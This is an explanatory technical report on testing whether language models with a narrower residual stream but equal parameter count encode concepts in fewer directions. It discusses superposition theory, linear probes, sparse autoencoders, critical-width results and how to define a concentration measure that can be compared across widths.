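# Does a narrower residual stream concentrate concepts? How to test it in language models of equal size

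## The question and the terms it needs

A transformer language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Every layer takes that vector as input and adds something to it. Researchers call this vector the residual stream, and the number of entries in it is the model's width. Engineers fix the width and the number of layers before training, so two models can have the same number of parameters (the trained numbers inside them) but very different widths. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a series of such models, ranging from one that is 1,216 wide with 16 layers and 407 million parameters to one that is 640 wide with 70 layers and 409 million parameters.

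The claim under test is that, of two models with the same number of parameters, the one with the narrower residual stream encodes a given concept in fewer directions. A concept here is any property of the text or of the model's behaviour that people can label, such as whether a review is positive or whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Having less room might lead a model to use fewer directions for each concept, but the model could also let concepts overlap or drop some of them. No published study appears to have compared models of several widths with matched parameter counts using both of the usual measurement methods.

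### Why the answer would matter

One reason to ask is monitoring. Developers increasingly attach small classifiers, called probes, to a model's internal vectors to catch misuse or deception. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces how probes went from a diagnostic technique to an active safety monitor, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) attributes their appeal to low compute, because they reuse numbers that the model computes anyway. A more compact concept would mainly improve coverage, since a linear probe on 1,216 coordinates already takes very little compute. An auditor has only one direction to watch if a single direction carries the concept, whereas a monitor on one of ten directions can miss cases that show up only in the other nine.

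There is some direct evidence on steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model produces its answer. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour. Their steering vector was the average difference between the model's activations (its internal vectors) on answers that match the behaviour and on answers that do not. It pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of the samples, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. Steering worked best where the individual differences pointed in similar directions. In a master's thesis on the same model, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) attributes the failures to behaviours that no single direction approximates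 well. A coherent direction therefore seems to help steering, but both studies used the same model, so they cannot show whether width matters.

Shape (the combination of width and number of layers) also matters because much interpretability work rests on a handful of open models. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) analyses models including GPT-2 Small (768 wide, 12 layers), Gemma 2 2B (2,304 wide, 26 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B (4,096 wide, 32 layers). If width alone changes how a model stores concepts, a finding from one of these might not apply to another model, even one of the same size. Future models may also have different shapes. Wang and colleagues found that the standard design got slightly worse as they moved parameters from width into depth, while two newer ways of connecting the layers kept improving down to the 640-wide model.

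### The residual stream and its width

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token, and each layer then adds its output. For example, in a stream with only three coordinates, the embedding might be (1, 0, 0). If the first layer adds (0, 2, 0) and the second adds (0, −1, 1), the stream holds (1, 1, 1). The second layer has cancelled half of what the first one wrote. Real layers may do this too, as the paper reports hints of neurons that clear space in the stream for later use.

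Real streams are much wider, usually 768 to 8,192 coordinates according to *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026). The parameter count of the layers grows roughly with the number of layers times the square of the width, so a model with half the width needs about four times as many layers to keep the same parameter count. A narrower model of equal size is therefore always deeper, and any comparison between the two varies depth as well as width.

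The claim is about directions in the residual stream because the stream's individual coordinates have no meaning of their own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, and rotate the weights that read from it and write to it to match, without changing what the model does. The number of coordinates that respond to a concept therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

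### Concepts as directions, and superposition

A direction is an arrow in the space of the stream. On the usual hypothesis, each concept has its own direction, and the stream is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) writes this as x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ, where x is the stream, aᵢ the direction of concept i and zᵢ its strength. Guha illustrates the simplest case with three coordinates, where (1, 0, 0) could stand for "cat" and (0, 1, 0) for "dog". A text about both would give (1, 1, 0), and the model would have room for exactly one more concept.

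Models can get round that limit by using directions that aren't all at right angles to each other. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features (their word for what is here a concept) into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network represented all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Having more concept directions than coordinates is called superposition. It causes interference, because activating one feature also produces a signal along the directions of others. Neighbouring directions in the pentagon have a cosine of 0.31, so a feature at full strength registers at about a third of that strength along each neighbour's direction.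 Interference does little harm when features seldom occur together.

Some concepts take up more than one direction. *Talking Heads* traces one mechanism in GPT-2 to a three-dimensional subspace of the model's activations, and *Projecting Assumptions* starts from the observation that some concepts are inherently low-dimensional and others are not. It therefore makes sense to ask whether the number of directions per concept changes with width.

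### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each coordinate of the stream by a weight and adds the results to get a score. To build one for answerability, as *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) does, a researcher runs labelled questions through the model, records the stream, and fits the weights so that answerable questions score high and the rest score low. The weights form a vector, so a probe also has a direction.

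A probe's direction can differ from the direction in which the model writes the concept. Garg and colleagues show why, using the concepts "cat" and "happy". As a numerical example, suppose that "cat" adds (1, 0, 0) to the stream and "happy" adds (0.6, 0, 0.8). A probe with weights (1, 0, 0) would score 0.6 on a happy text without any cat. A probe with weights (1, 0, −0.75) scores perfectly, with 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". To score 0 for "happy", it has to be at right angles to the "happy" direction, which turns it about 37 degrees away from the direction in which the model writes "cat".

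A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network trained, without labels, to rebuild the stream x from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is called a latent. The encoder computes how active each latent is, fᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ·x + cᵢ), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder then adds up the latents' directions dᵢ, each weighted by its activity, to get x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a constant vector. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂ while keeping most latents at zero, either by penalizing their total activity or by allowing only a fixed number to be active. With a dictionary of five latents on a three-coordinate stream, one token in a sentence about a cat might set one latent to 1.8, another to 0.3 and the other three to zero. The SAE's L0 is the average number of active latents per token, and this token would count as 2 in that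 average.

Real dictionaries are far larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the stream. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images.

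An SAE is trained without concept labels, so a researcher studying a particular concept needs labelled examples to find it among the latents. The usual method is a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier that may use only k latents. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses ordinary probes on the residual stream to test whether concepts from 113 labelled tasks are recoverable at all, then probes on five, two and one latents to test how concentrated they are. A concept that is easily recovered from the stream can still be hard to predict from one latent.

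### Concentration and crowding

Concentration is how few directions or latents carry a given share of the information about one concept. Crowding is how much the directions of different concepts overlap. The claim is about concentration. The two properties are independent, though they are easy to confuse because both sound like effects of limited space. Three arrangements of "cat" and "happy" in a three-coordinate stream show this independence.

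| Arrangement | "Cat" adds | "Happy" adds | Directions for "cat" | Overlap (cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Crowded | (1, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Spread | (1, 0, 0) for house cats, (0, 1, 0) for lions | (0, 0, 1) | 2 | 0 |

Compared with the separate case, the crowded case raises the overlap from 0 to 0.6 but keeps each concept on one direction. The spread case gives "cat" two directions instead of one, and neither overlaps with "happy".

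The spread arrangement causes problems in practice. A monitor on the first coordinate misses every lion, and a steering vector built from equal numbers of house cats and lions is (0.5, 0.5, 0), which matches neither. Yet a linear probe with weights (1, 1, 0) works perfectly, scoring 1 on both animals and 0 on "happy". An accurate probe therefore does not show that a concept is concentrated. An SAE on the same stream may well give house cats and lions separate latents. This is one way the two instruments can give different results for the same model even when both work correctly.

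There is some evidence that crowding changes with width, at least in simple networks. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) varied the width of a hidden layer and measured how far the effect of an individual item shared directions with the effect of the class it belonged to. In networks with a ReLU, wider layers had less sharing (a coefficient of −0.383 on width). In purely linear networks, width made no difference. Because the result concerns overlap between two effects in a hidden layer, not a transformer's residual stream, it can't be cited for or against the claim that a narrower residual stream concentrates concepts.

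A model can also fail to represent a concept at all. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, a feature could get its own dimension, share one, or go unlearned. A concept missing from a narrow model takes up no directions, so counting directions alone would make it look extremely compact. A test therefore has to establish that a concept is recoverable before measuring how compact it is.

### Two things called width

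Many papers also use "width" for the number of latents in an SAE, which this report calls the dictionary size. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, write about "narrow" SAEs and vary SAE width from 128 to 65,536 latents, mostly on Gemma 2 2B, whose residual stream always has 2,304 coordinates. A reader searching for the effects of narrowness may mistake that paper for evidence about narrow models.

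*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) reports "width scaling" in which the dictionary grows 64-fold, from about 16,000 latents to a million, while the language model stays the same. The number of latents that it counts as causal rose from 328 to 1,427. Because such a count can more than quadruple on one model, a difference in counts between two models is little evidence of a difference between the models themselves without accounting for the effect of the dictionaries.

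For models of different widths, "the same dictionary" can mean either the same number of latents or the same expansion factor, which is the dictionary size divided by the model's width. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* lists SAEs with 16,384 latents for both Gemma 3 1B, which is 1,152 wide, and Gemma 2 2B, which is 2,304 wide, so their expansion factors are about 14 and 7. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) matched neither quantity. Its 512-wide transformer had an expansion factor of 64 and 32,768 latents, while its 768-wide Mamba model had an expansion factor of 16 and 12,288 latents. The paper acknowledges that this is a confound. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a larger dictionary may use several finer latents to reconstruct what a smaller one covers with a single latent.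 The narrower model, which had the larger dictionary, would then look less concentrated because of its SAE.

### The order of work

A fair test starts with a theoretical prediction, made before anyone looks at data, of whether concentration should rise or fall as the stream narrows and whether crowding should move with it. The tester then needs a measure of concentration that means the same thing at 640 coordinates as at 1,216. The next step is to choose models with the same parameter count but different widths, and to check what else differs between them. Linear probes should be used first because they need only labels and activations and can establish that every model still has the concept. SAEs come next, and each model needs its own, with a dictionary size that the tester has to choose and justify. Finally, if probes and SAEs give different results for the effect of width, the tester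 has to find out whether the difference comes from the models or the instruments.

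## What theory predicts when the residual stream gets narrower

The intuitive case for the claim runs in four steps:

1. A narrower residual stream has less room.
2. The model has to fit the same concepts into it, so they get in one another's way more.
3. To save room, the model uses fewer directions for each concept.
4. An SAE trained on that stream therefore needs fewer latents for each concept.

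A narrower stream has less room by definition, which plausibly leads to crowding if each layer still has to hold about as many concepts. But crowding alone does not reduce the number of directions per concept. A concept with one direction can't have fewer, and a concept with several loses some only if training merges or drops its parts. Even then, an SAE may use several latents for one direction. Predicting fewer directions per concept from crowding therefore requires a further premise, and most of the theory on narrow streams is about crowding and loss of concepts instead.

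The papers use different letters for the same quantities. Here d is always the width and n the number of concepts.

### A direction of its own, a shared one, or none

The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues show what can happen to a concept when room runs short. The input is a list z of n concept strengths. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a stream of d coordinates, x = Wz, and the same matrix reads it back:

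ẑ = ReLU(WᵀWz + b)

Column i of W is the direction aᵢ in which the network writes concept i, and b holds one constant per concept. Training minimises the squared error between z and ẑ, with each concept's error weighted by its importance Iᵢ.

The loss has two competing parts, which are easiest to see for an input with a single concept i at full strength. Failing to return concept i adds Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|aᵢ|² + bᵢ))². Each other concept j that the input wrongly activates adds Iⱼ ReLU(aᵢ·aⱼ + bⱼ)². With the ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss, and a slightly negative bⱼ cancels small positive ones as well. Without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, and the best network never stores more than d concepts.

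A network with two coordinates can represent two equally important concepts, each present independently with probability p, with zero error by giving each its own direction. With one coordinate, it can keep one concept and output a constant for the other, which gives an average error of p/3 − p²/4. It can also share the coordinate by writing one concept as +1 and the other as −1. It then recovers each concept perfectly when only that one is present, but the two partly cancel when both are present, which gives an average error of p²/3. At p = 0.1, the error is 0.031 for dropping a concept and 0.003 for sharing. Sharing has the lower error as long as p is below 4/7.

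If one concept matters much less than the other, dropping it can be better than having the two share a dimension. For example, if the second concept is a tenth as important as the first and each is present 30% of the time, dropping the second adds about 0.008 to the loss, while sharing adds about 0.017. Elhage and colleagues varied importance and frequency in small networks of this kind and found that the networks switched sharply between outcomes, and concepts did not fade gradually.

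When the two concepts share the coordinate, each still has exactly one direction. Elhage and colleagues do define a quantity that falls, the dimensionality of a concept:

Dᵢ = |aᵢ|² / Σⱼ (âᵢ·aⱼ)²

Here âᵢ is aᵢ scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all concepts including i. D is 1 for a concept with a dimension to itself, 1/2 for each concept in an opposite pair, 2/5 for each concept in a pentagon and 0 for a concept that the network has dropped. A fall from 1 to 2/5 means that the concept is more crowded, not more compact, because it still has one direction but other concepts now overlap with it.

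### Noise from crowding

Crowding makes a concept harder to read even if nothing else about it changes. Two random directions of length 1 in a stream of width d have an average squared overlap of 1/d. Suppose we read one concept along its own direction while 100 others are active at strength 1. Each of the others adds a small positive or negative error, and the combined error has a standard deviation of √(100/d). That is about 0.29 at a width of 1,152 and 0.22 at a width of 2,048.

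The concept contributes 1 when present and 0 when absent, so a sensible threshold is 0.5. If the noise follows a bell curve, this readout is wrong in about 4.5% of cases in the narrower stream and 1.2% in the wider one. The concept has one direction in both streams, but a tester who saw only the accuracies could easily mistake this gap for a difference in how compactly the models encode the concept.

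*Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses essentially the same approximation for large toy networks, and the predictions matched the loss of the networks trained in the paper. Real concept directions are probably not random, though, and a trained probe can turn away from the concepts that interfere most. The example shows how large an effect to expect if the directions are random and the probe doesn't adjust for interference.

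### The further premise that concentration needs

A narrower stream can concentrate a concept only if the concept would otherwise occupy several directions and the shortage of room reduces their number. The toy model contains a mechanism for this. Elhage and colleagues trained networks on groups of concepts that always appear together, though with independent strengths. When there was enough room, the networks learned to represent the concepts in a group at right angles to each other. With less room the concepts ended up side by side, and with less still they merged. When two concepts a and b merged, the network kept only the combination (a + b)/√2 and lost the difference between them.

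Suppose that "legal text" has two parts that usually occur together, citations of statutes and formal wording, and that each has its own direction. Merging the two directions into one would be real concentration, but the model would no longer distinguish a passage full of citations from one full of formal phrases.

There is little evidence that reducing width has this effect in practice. The merging experiment used six concepts, in three pairs, and varied how often they occurred while keeping the width fixed at two coordinates. No pair merged when each concept appeared in fewer than about 5% of inputs, and all three pairs had merged by the time each concept appeared in 25%. Most concepts in text are probably much rarer than that.

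Another experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to represent two sets of ten co-occurring concepts in ten coordinates. The ten directions within each set stayed nearly at right angles, and the overlap was between the two sets. If "legal text" were one of those sets, it would have stayed spread over all ten dimensions but shared them with the other set. This fits the penalties described above, because overlap between concepts that are always active together causes interference every time they are active.

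When parts excluded each other, the toy networks tended to place them in opposite directions. A short text about house cats seldom mentions lions, so a network might write house cats as +1 and lions as −1 along the same axis. The broader concept "cat" is then as concentrated as possible, because it lies on a single axis. But no linear probe on that axis can detect it, because the probe would have to score both +1 and −1 higher than 0, the value when the text mentions neither animal.

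The last step of the intuitive argument, from fewer directions to fewer latents, can also fail. Suppose "cat" adds (1, 0, 0) to the stream and "happy" adds (0, 0, 1). A text about a happy cat gives (1, 0, 1). An SAE with one latent for each concept needs a total activity of 2 to rebuild it, whereas a single latent along the combined direction needs only √2, or about 1.41. An SAE trained with a penalty on total activity may therefore learn a "happy cat" latent if such texts are common. "Cat" would then show up in two latents despite having a single direction in the model.

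### Storing a concept and reading it are different things

A narrow model may store a concept that a linear probe cannot read. Garg and colleagues separate two claims that researchers often treat as one. The first, linear representation, is the usual picture of the stream as a weighted sum of concept directions. Linear accessibility is the further claim that, for every concept, some fixed weighted sum of the coordinates gives back its strength. In work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Garg and colleagues show that the two need different widths. Suppose there are n concepts and at most k are active at once:

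| How the concepts are read | Width that is enough | Width that is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| By a suitable nonlinear decoder | order of k log(n/k) | not part of their result |
| By linear probes | order of k² log n | order of (k²/log k) · log(n/k) |

"Order of" means that the formulas omit constant factors, which for the linear bounds depend on how much error one accepts. The formulas therefore show how the required width grows but cannot give the capacity of a particular model. With a million concepts, 20 of them active, and ignoring constants, the nonlinear formula gives a width of about 220, and the width necessary for linear probes is about 1,400. Doubling the number of active concepts to 40 nearly doubles the first width, to about 400, and triples the second, to about 4,400.

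The square arises because the linear bounds cover every combination of k concepts, including the worst. At a width of 1,152, a typical overlap between random directions is 0.029. If the overlaps from 100 active concepts all had the same sign, they would add 2.9 to a readout, nearly three times the concept's own signal. With random signs they mostly cancel, which is why the total in the earlier example was less than 0.30. To keep the worst case below a given tolerance, every overlap has to be smaller than that tolerance divided by k. The typical overlap between random directions is inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so the width has to grow with k².

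A nonlinear decoder can avoid this by estimating the strengths of all concepts together. The classical method looks for the set of strengths with the smallest total that would produce the observed stream. It can attribute part of the signal to other active concepts, whereas a linear probe applies the same weights whatever else is active.

Nonlinearity alone is not enough to avoid the lower bound. Garg and colleagues prove that the bound still holds when the task is only to detect whether a concept is present, and that adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe does not help. A standard SAE's encoder has this form, so it has the same worst-case limit as a linear probe. Garg and colleagues do not determine how much a two-layer decoder would gain.

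As the stream narrows, linear probes reach their limit before the best nonlinear decoder does. If a linear probe loses accuracy in the narrower model, the concept may be gone, or it may still be there in a form that the probe cannot separate from the rest. A probe that works in both models rules out this ambiguity for that concept, at least on the texts tested.

Overlap between writing directions can be a misleading measure of crowding. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which the directions that write different concepts are nearly parallel, yet linear probes still recover every concept. They add one large vector to all the writing directions and a different large vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to all the probes. This works because, as with "cat" and "happy" earlier, each probe only has to be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' writing directions. Two models could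 therefore differ greatly in the overlap of their writing directions merely because one adds a large shared component. The construction needs long vectors. If all the vectors have length close to 1, the directions for different concepts are again nearly perpendicular.

### The width at which concepts start to disappear

Guo and colleagues worked out when a toy network stops storing every concept. Their main experiment used 10,000 equally important and equally frequent concepts, with an average of E = 50 active at once. In wide networks, every concept had a direction of about the same length. In narrow networks, the concepts split into two groups, one with directions of ordinary length and one with directions of almost zero length, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups.

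They count the stored concepts with a participation ratio, r = (Σ sᵢ²)² / Σ sᵢ⁴, where sᵢ is the length of concept i's direction. If 3,000 concepts have equal length and the rest have length zero, r is 3,000. As the width increases, r rises smoothly until it reaches n. The width at which this happens is the critical width, which Guo and colleagues call m* and for which they derive

m* ~ E log(n/E)

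At the critical width, two sources of error are of similar size. Dropping a concept adds a fixed amount of error, whatever the width. Storing it adds noise, which grows with the number of active concepts and shrinks as the stream widens. The constant in front of the formula depends on how the concept strengths vary, and for the strengths they used (uniform between 0 and 2), their derivation gives exactly 1. With natural logarithms, 50 active concepts out of 10,000 then need a width of about 265. This figure is rough because the derivation assumes a very large network and, as they acknowledge, gets the effect of varying strengths wrong.

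The formula probably differs from the k² of Garg and colleagues because Guo and colleagues measure the average error over random inputs, where interference mostly cancels, while Garg and colleagues require every combination to be read correctly. The readout is unlikely to explain the difference, since the toy network reads each concept with just a weighted sum, a constant and a ReLU. The average case is more relevant to a probe whose accuracy is averaged over ordinary text, but a monitor that has to withstand deliberately chosen inputs is closer to the worst case.

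Narrowing the stream increases crowding only down to about the critical width. Above that width, a narrower stream holds the same concepts with more overlap, and the loss grows in proportion to 1/d. Below it, the network mainly drops concepts. Guo and colleagues found that the number of stored concepts per coordinate peaked around the critical width, so narrowing the stream further made it slightly less crowded. Elhage and colleagues had seen something similar in networks with many more concepts than coordinates, where doubling the width doubled the number of concepts learned.

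Which concepts are lost first depends on how frequent they are in the data. When Guo and colleagues made some concepts more frequent than others, the network stored the frequent ones first, with more room and less noise. The critical width rose because the rarest concepts were stored last. A test of width using only common concepts, such as the language of a text, could therefore miss the effect.

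### A minimum width for distilled models

Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, carry this reasoning over to language models. Distillation means training a small "student" model to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Their minimum-width theorem holds that a student of width d can keep at most d · g(α) of the teacher's concepts, where α is the probability that a given concept is absent and

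g(α) = 1 / ((1 − α) ln(1/(1 − α)))

If the student keeps the most important concepts, the importance of the others sets a lower bound on its loss. The theorem assumes that the stream is the main bottleneck and that the student allocates its capacity optimally. The critical width is n/g(α). If E = n(1 − α) is the average number of active concepts, this width equals E ln(n/E), which is the formula of Guo and colleagues with a constant of 1.

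The printed formula fails for dense concepts. Sarkar and Deka state that g is 1 when α is 0, meaning that concepts that are always present need one coordinate each. But at α = 0 the logarithm is zero, so the formula divides by zero, and just above that point it gives enormous values. Its minimum between 0 and 1 is e, about 2.72, at α ≈ 0.63, so it never gives 1. Below 0.63, g rises as concepts become more common, when it should fall. By the formula, four concepts present 70% of the time (α = 0.3) would fit in one coordinate, but only about three present 20% of the time (α = 0.8) would. The formula makes sense only above 0.63, and even there it is an approximation for sparse concepts with its constant set to 1. The experiments stay within that range, with α between 0.80 and 0.99 in toy networks and about 0.99 in a language model.

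Sarkar and Deka trained toy student networks for 48 combinations of width, number of concepts and sparsity. Predicted and actual loss floors had a correlation of 0.93, so the formula ranked the students well, but it was much worse at predicting the size of the floor. The abstract gives a median accuracy above 93%, while the results give a mean absolute percentage error of 93.9%. Both can be true only if a minority of predictions were very far off. Sarkar and Deka note that the formula systematically overestimates the floors.

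The language model was Pythia-410M, the teacher, which has 24 layers and a width of 1,024. An SAE on layer 12 had 28,665 latents in regular use and about 218 active on each token, which gives a critical width of 1,065. By this estimate, the teacher is slightly too narrow for its concepts. The estimate assumes that SAE latents are the model's concepts, and it depends heavily on how many are active per token (L0). For layer 8, the main text gives an L0 of about 7,400 in the description of training and 235 in the results. An L0 of 235 gives a critical width of 1,147, while 7,400 would give more than 10,000.

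They then distilled the teacher into five students, all with 24 layers:

| Student width | Parameters | Loss floor (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 18 million | 1.320 |
| 256 | 45 million | 1.008 |
| 512 | 127 million | 0.733 |
| 768 | 247 million | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 405 million | 0.586 |

The loss here is the divergence between the student's and the teacher's predictions. The floors fall as width increases, as the theorem predicts, but the number of parameters rises more than twentyfold over the same range, so almost any account of model size would predict the same order. The student as wide as the teacher still has a floor of 0.586, and Sarkar and Deka attribute nearly all of it to causes other than width. After adding a constant for this and rescaling the predictions, they get a very close fit (R² = 0.993), though to only five points.

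Sarkar and Deka used linear probes to test for six concepts in the teacher and three of the students: whether a text is a question, is in French, contains code, or is about sports, law or medicine. Even the student of width 128 kept all six. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 98.9% for French and from 96.5% to 94.1% for sports, and rose from 84.0% to 86.9% for code. An eightfold cut in width and the loss of most of the parameters hardly affected whether these concepts were readable. Each probe used the average of the stream over a whole passage, which probably removes much of the noise that a probe on single tokens would face.

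To explain this, Sarkar and Deka suggest that hundreds of SAE latents support each broad concept, and that the narrow student drops many of the fine-grained ones but keeps enough of the important ones. If so, this is a second way narrowing could concentrate a concept. "French text" would depend on fewer directions because the student no longer represents some kinds of French text separately. But they did not train SAEs on the students or count directions there. The probes show only that some readable information about the concept survived, which is equally compatible with the concept keeping all its directions and those directions becoming more crowded.

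### The opposite prediction from scaling laws

The argument so far has assumed that a narrower model has as many concepts to store at each layer as a wider one. Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, drops that assumption and reaches the opposite conclusion about crowding. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) had found that, at a fixed number of parameters, a transformer's performance depends only weakly on its shape. Katta infers from this that two models of equal size and equal loss have learned the same concepts, and then divides that fixed set among the layers.

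A model of twice the width has only a quarter of the layers, so each layer has to hold four times as many concepts in twice as many coordinates. With a stock of 400,000 concepts, the two assumptions work out as follows:

| | Narrow model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Layers | 40 | 10 |
| Width² × layers | 40 million | 40 million |
| Concepts per coordinate if the layers divide the stock | 10 | 20 |
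| Concepts per coordinate if every layer holds the whole stock | 400 | 200 |

If the layers divide the stock, the wider model is twice as crowded. If every layer holds all of it, the narrower one is.

Katta rejects the conclusion that wide models are more crowded. How densely a model can pack concepts depends on how rare they are in the text, which is the same for both models, so the same concepts should not fit twice as densely in one of them. From this contradiction, Katta concludes that either superposition within single layers is not a complete theory of how models store concepts, or models with equal performance do not learn identical concepts. Katta suggests that concepts might extend over several layers, but does not work out a theory of this.

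The premise of equal performance is only roughly true, since the standard design in *DepthBench* got slightly worse as the stream narrowed. But which of the two predictions follows depends on how many concepts we assume a single layer's stream has to hold. In the example, the wide, shallow model is more crowded if each of its layers holds more than twice as many concepts as each layer of the narrow, deep model. If the ratio is below two, the narrow model is more crowded.

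This depends on how long a concept stays in the stream. If each concept stays for a fixed number of layers, such as three, before later layers erase it, then a model with a quarter of the layers holds four times as many concepts at each layer, and Katta's division is correct. If each concept stays for a fixed share of the depth, such as a third, then both models hold equally many at each layer and the narrower stream is more crowded. The second case seems more likely for broad concepts such as language or topic, because whatever a layer writes remains in the stream until another layer removes it. Intermediate results that only the next few layers need could well stay for a fixed number of layers.

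There is little evidence either way. Sarkar and Deka found 31,006, 28,665 and 29,169 latents in use at layers 8, 12 and 16 of Pythia-410M. These counts are weak evidence that the layers hold similar numbers of concepts, because each dictionary had only 32,768 latents, which left the counts little room to differ. Similar counts also would not show that the concepts were the same. A more direct check would be to fit a probe for a concept at one layer and count how many layers the same direction still works at, in both the deep narrow model and the shallow wide one. If that number grows in proportion to depth, the narrow model should be more crowded. If it is the same in both models, the wide one should be.

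## Defining concentration so that widths can be compared

Testing either prediction requires a measure of concentration that is comparable across widths. Most of the obvious measures are not, some because they depend on the choice of axes and others because they grow with width regardless of what the model has learned.

### Counting coordinates

A linear probe has one weight per coordinate, w₁ to w_d. We define the number of coordinates it needs as the fewest whose squared weights add up to at least 90% of the total. A probe with squared weights of 6, 3, 1 and 0 needs two.

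The participation ratio, which Guo and colleagues used to count stored concepts, does the same job for the weights without a cut-off:

PR = (Σ wᵢ²)² / Σ wᵢ⁴

It is 1 when a single coordinate holds all the weight, and 2.2 for the four weights above.

The Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality, uses the sizes of the weights sorted from smallest to largest:

G = 1 − 2 Σₖ (|w|₍ₖ₎ / Σ|w|) · (d − k + ½)/d

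The Gini coefficient is 0 when all weights have the same size and close to 1 when one weight dominates. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) checked fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini coefficient met all six.

To see the scale problem, apply these measures to a direction picked at random, which carries no information about any concept. Its coordinates behave like draws from a bell curve, with an average square of 1 and an average fourth power of 3. The participation ratio is therefore about d²/(3d), or d/3. Benigni, Coste and Dubach (2026), in *The delocalization of eigenvectors of real elliptic matrices*, prove the equivalent limit for large d. The other values follow from the same bell curve:

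| Measure for a random direction | d = 1,152 | d = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates holding 50% of the squared weight | 143 | 254 |
| Coordinates holding 90% of the squared weight | 512 | 911 |
| Participation ratio | 384 | 683 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.41 | 0.41 |

By any of the three counts, the narrower model looks almost twice as concentrated, although neither model has learned anything.

### Rotating and widening the stream

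The Gini coefficient avoids this problem, but like the counts it depends on the stream's arbitrary axes. The rotation described earlier leaves a model unchanged only if the normalization step between layers is compatible with it. Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by its root-mean-square size, and rotation does not change that size. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the matching weight changes for a rotation Q: weights that read from the stream change from W_in to W_inQᵀ, and weights that write to it change from W_out to QW_out. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average over all coordinates, which singles out one direction, but one can first rewrite a LayerNorm model to use RMSNorm.

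Suppose a concept lies on one coordinate of a 1,152-wide model, so its participation ratio is 1. A random rotation of the residual stream raises the ratio to about 384 without changing the model's outputs.

Training may still favour some axes. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models to remove outlier coordinates before storing the models' numbers in 4 bits. A count over coordinates could easily reflect such outliers instead of the concept.

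One can also widen a model without changing what it computes, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) points out. Two simple ways are to add coordinates that are always zero, or to store every coordinate twice at a reduced scale. Here is what happens to a probe on a four-coordinate stream:

| Stream | Weights (up to scale) | Participation ratio | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
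| Original | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.50 |
| Zeros added | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 0.75 |
| Coordinates repeated | (1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.50 |

All three models compute the same function, but each measure gives two different values. Hurley and Rickard prove that if a measure ignores overall scale, falls when weight moves from a large coordinate to a small one, and stays the same when the vector is repeated, then it must rise when zeros are appended. So any measure over coordinates with the first two properties changes under at least one of the two widenings.

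Any proposed measure is therefore easy to check by applying it to a model, to a rotated copy and to a widened copy. If the three results differ, the measure isn't fit for comparing widths.

### Removing directions until the concept is gone

Another approach is to count the directions that must be removed before a probe can no longer detect the concept. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) describes the standard procedure, iterative nullspace projection, which trains a probe, projects its direction out of the stream, and repeats with a new probe on what remains until the probe fails. The number of rounds seems to be the quantity we want, because rotating the stream does not change it.

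Crowding raises the count even when a concept still has only one direction. In the crowded arrangement from earlier, the probe for "cat" has weights (1, 0, −0.75). Removing that direction leaves a single line on which "happy" registers at 1 and "cat" still registers at 0.6. If the two concepts vary independently and by equal amounts, the position along this line has a correlation of 0.51 with "cat", so a second probe works and the count is 2. In the separate arrangement the count is 1, although "cat" has one direction in both. If a narrower stream is more crowded, the procedure could make its concepts look less concentrated when only their overlap has changed.

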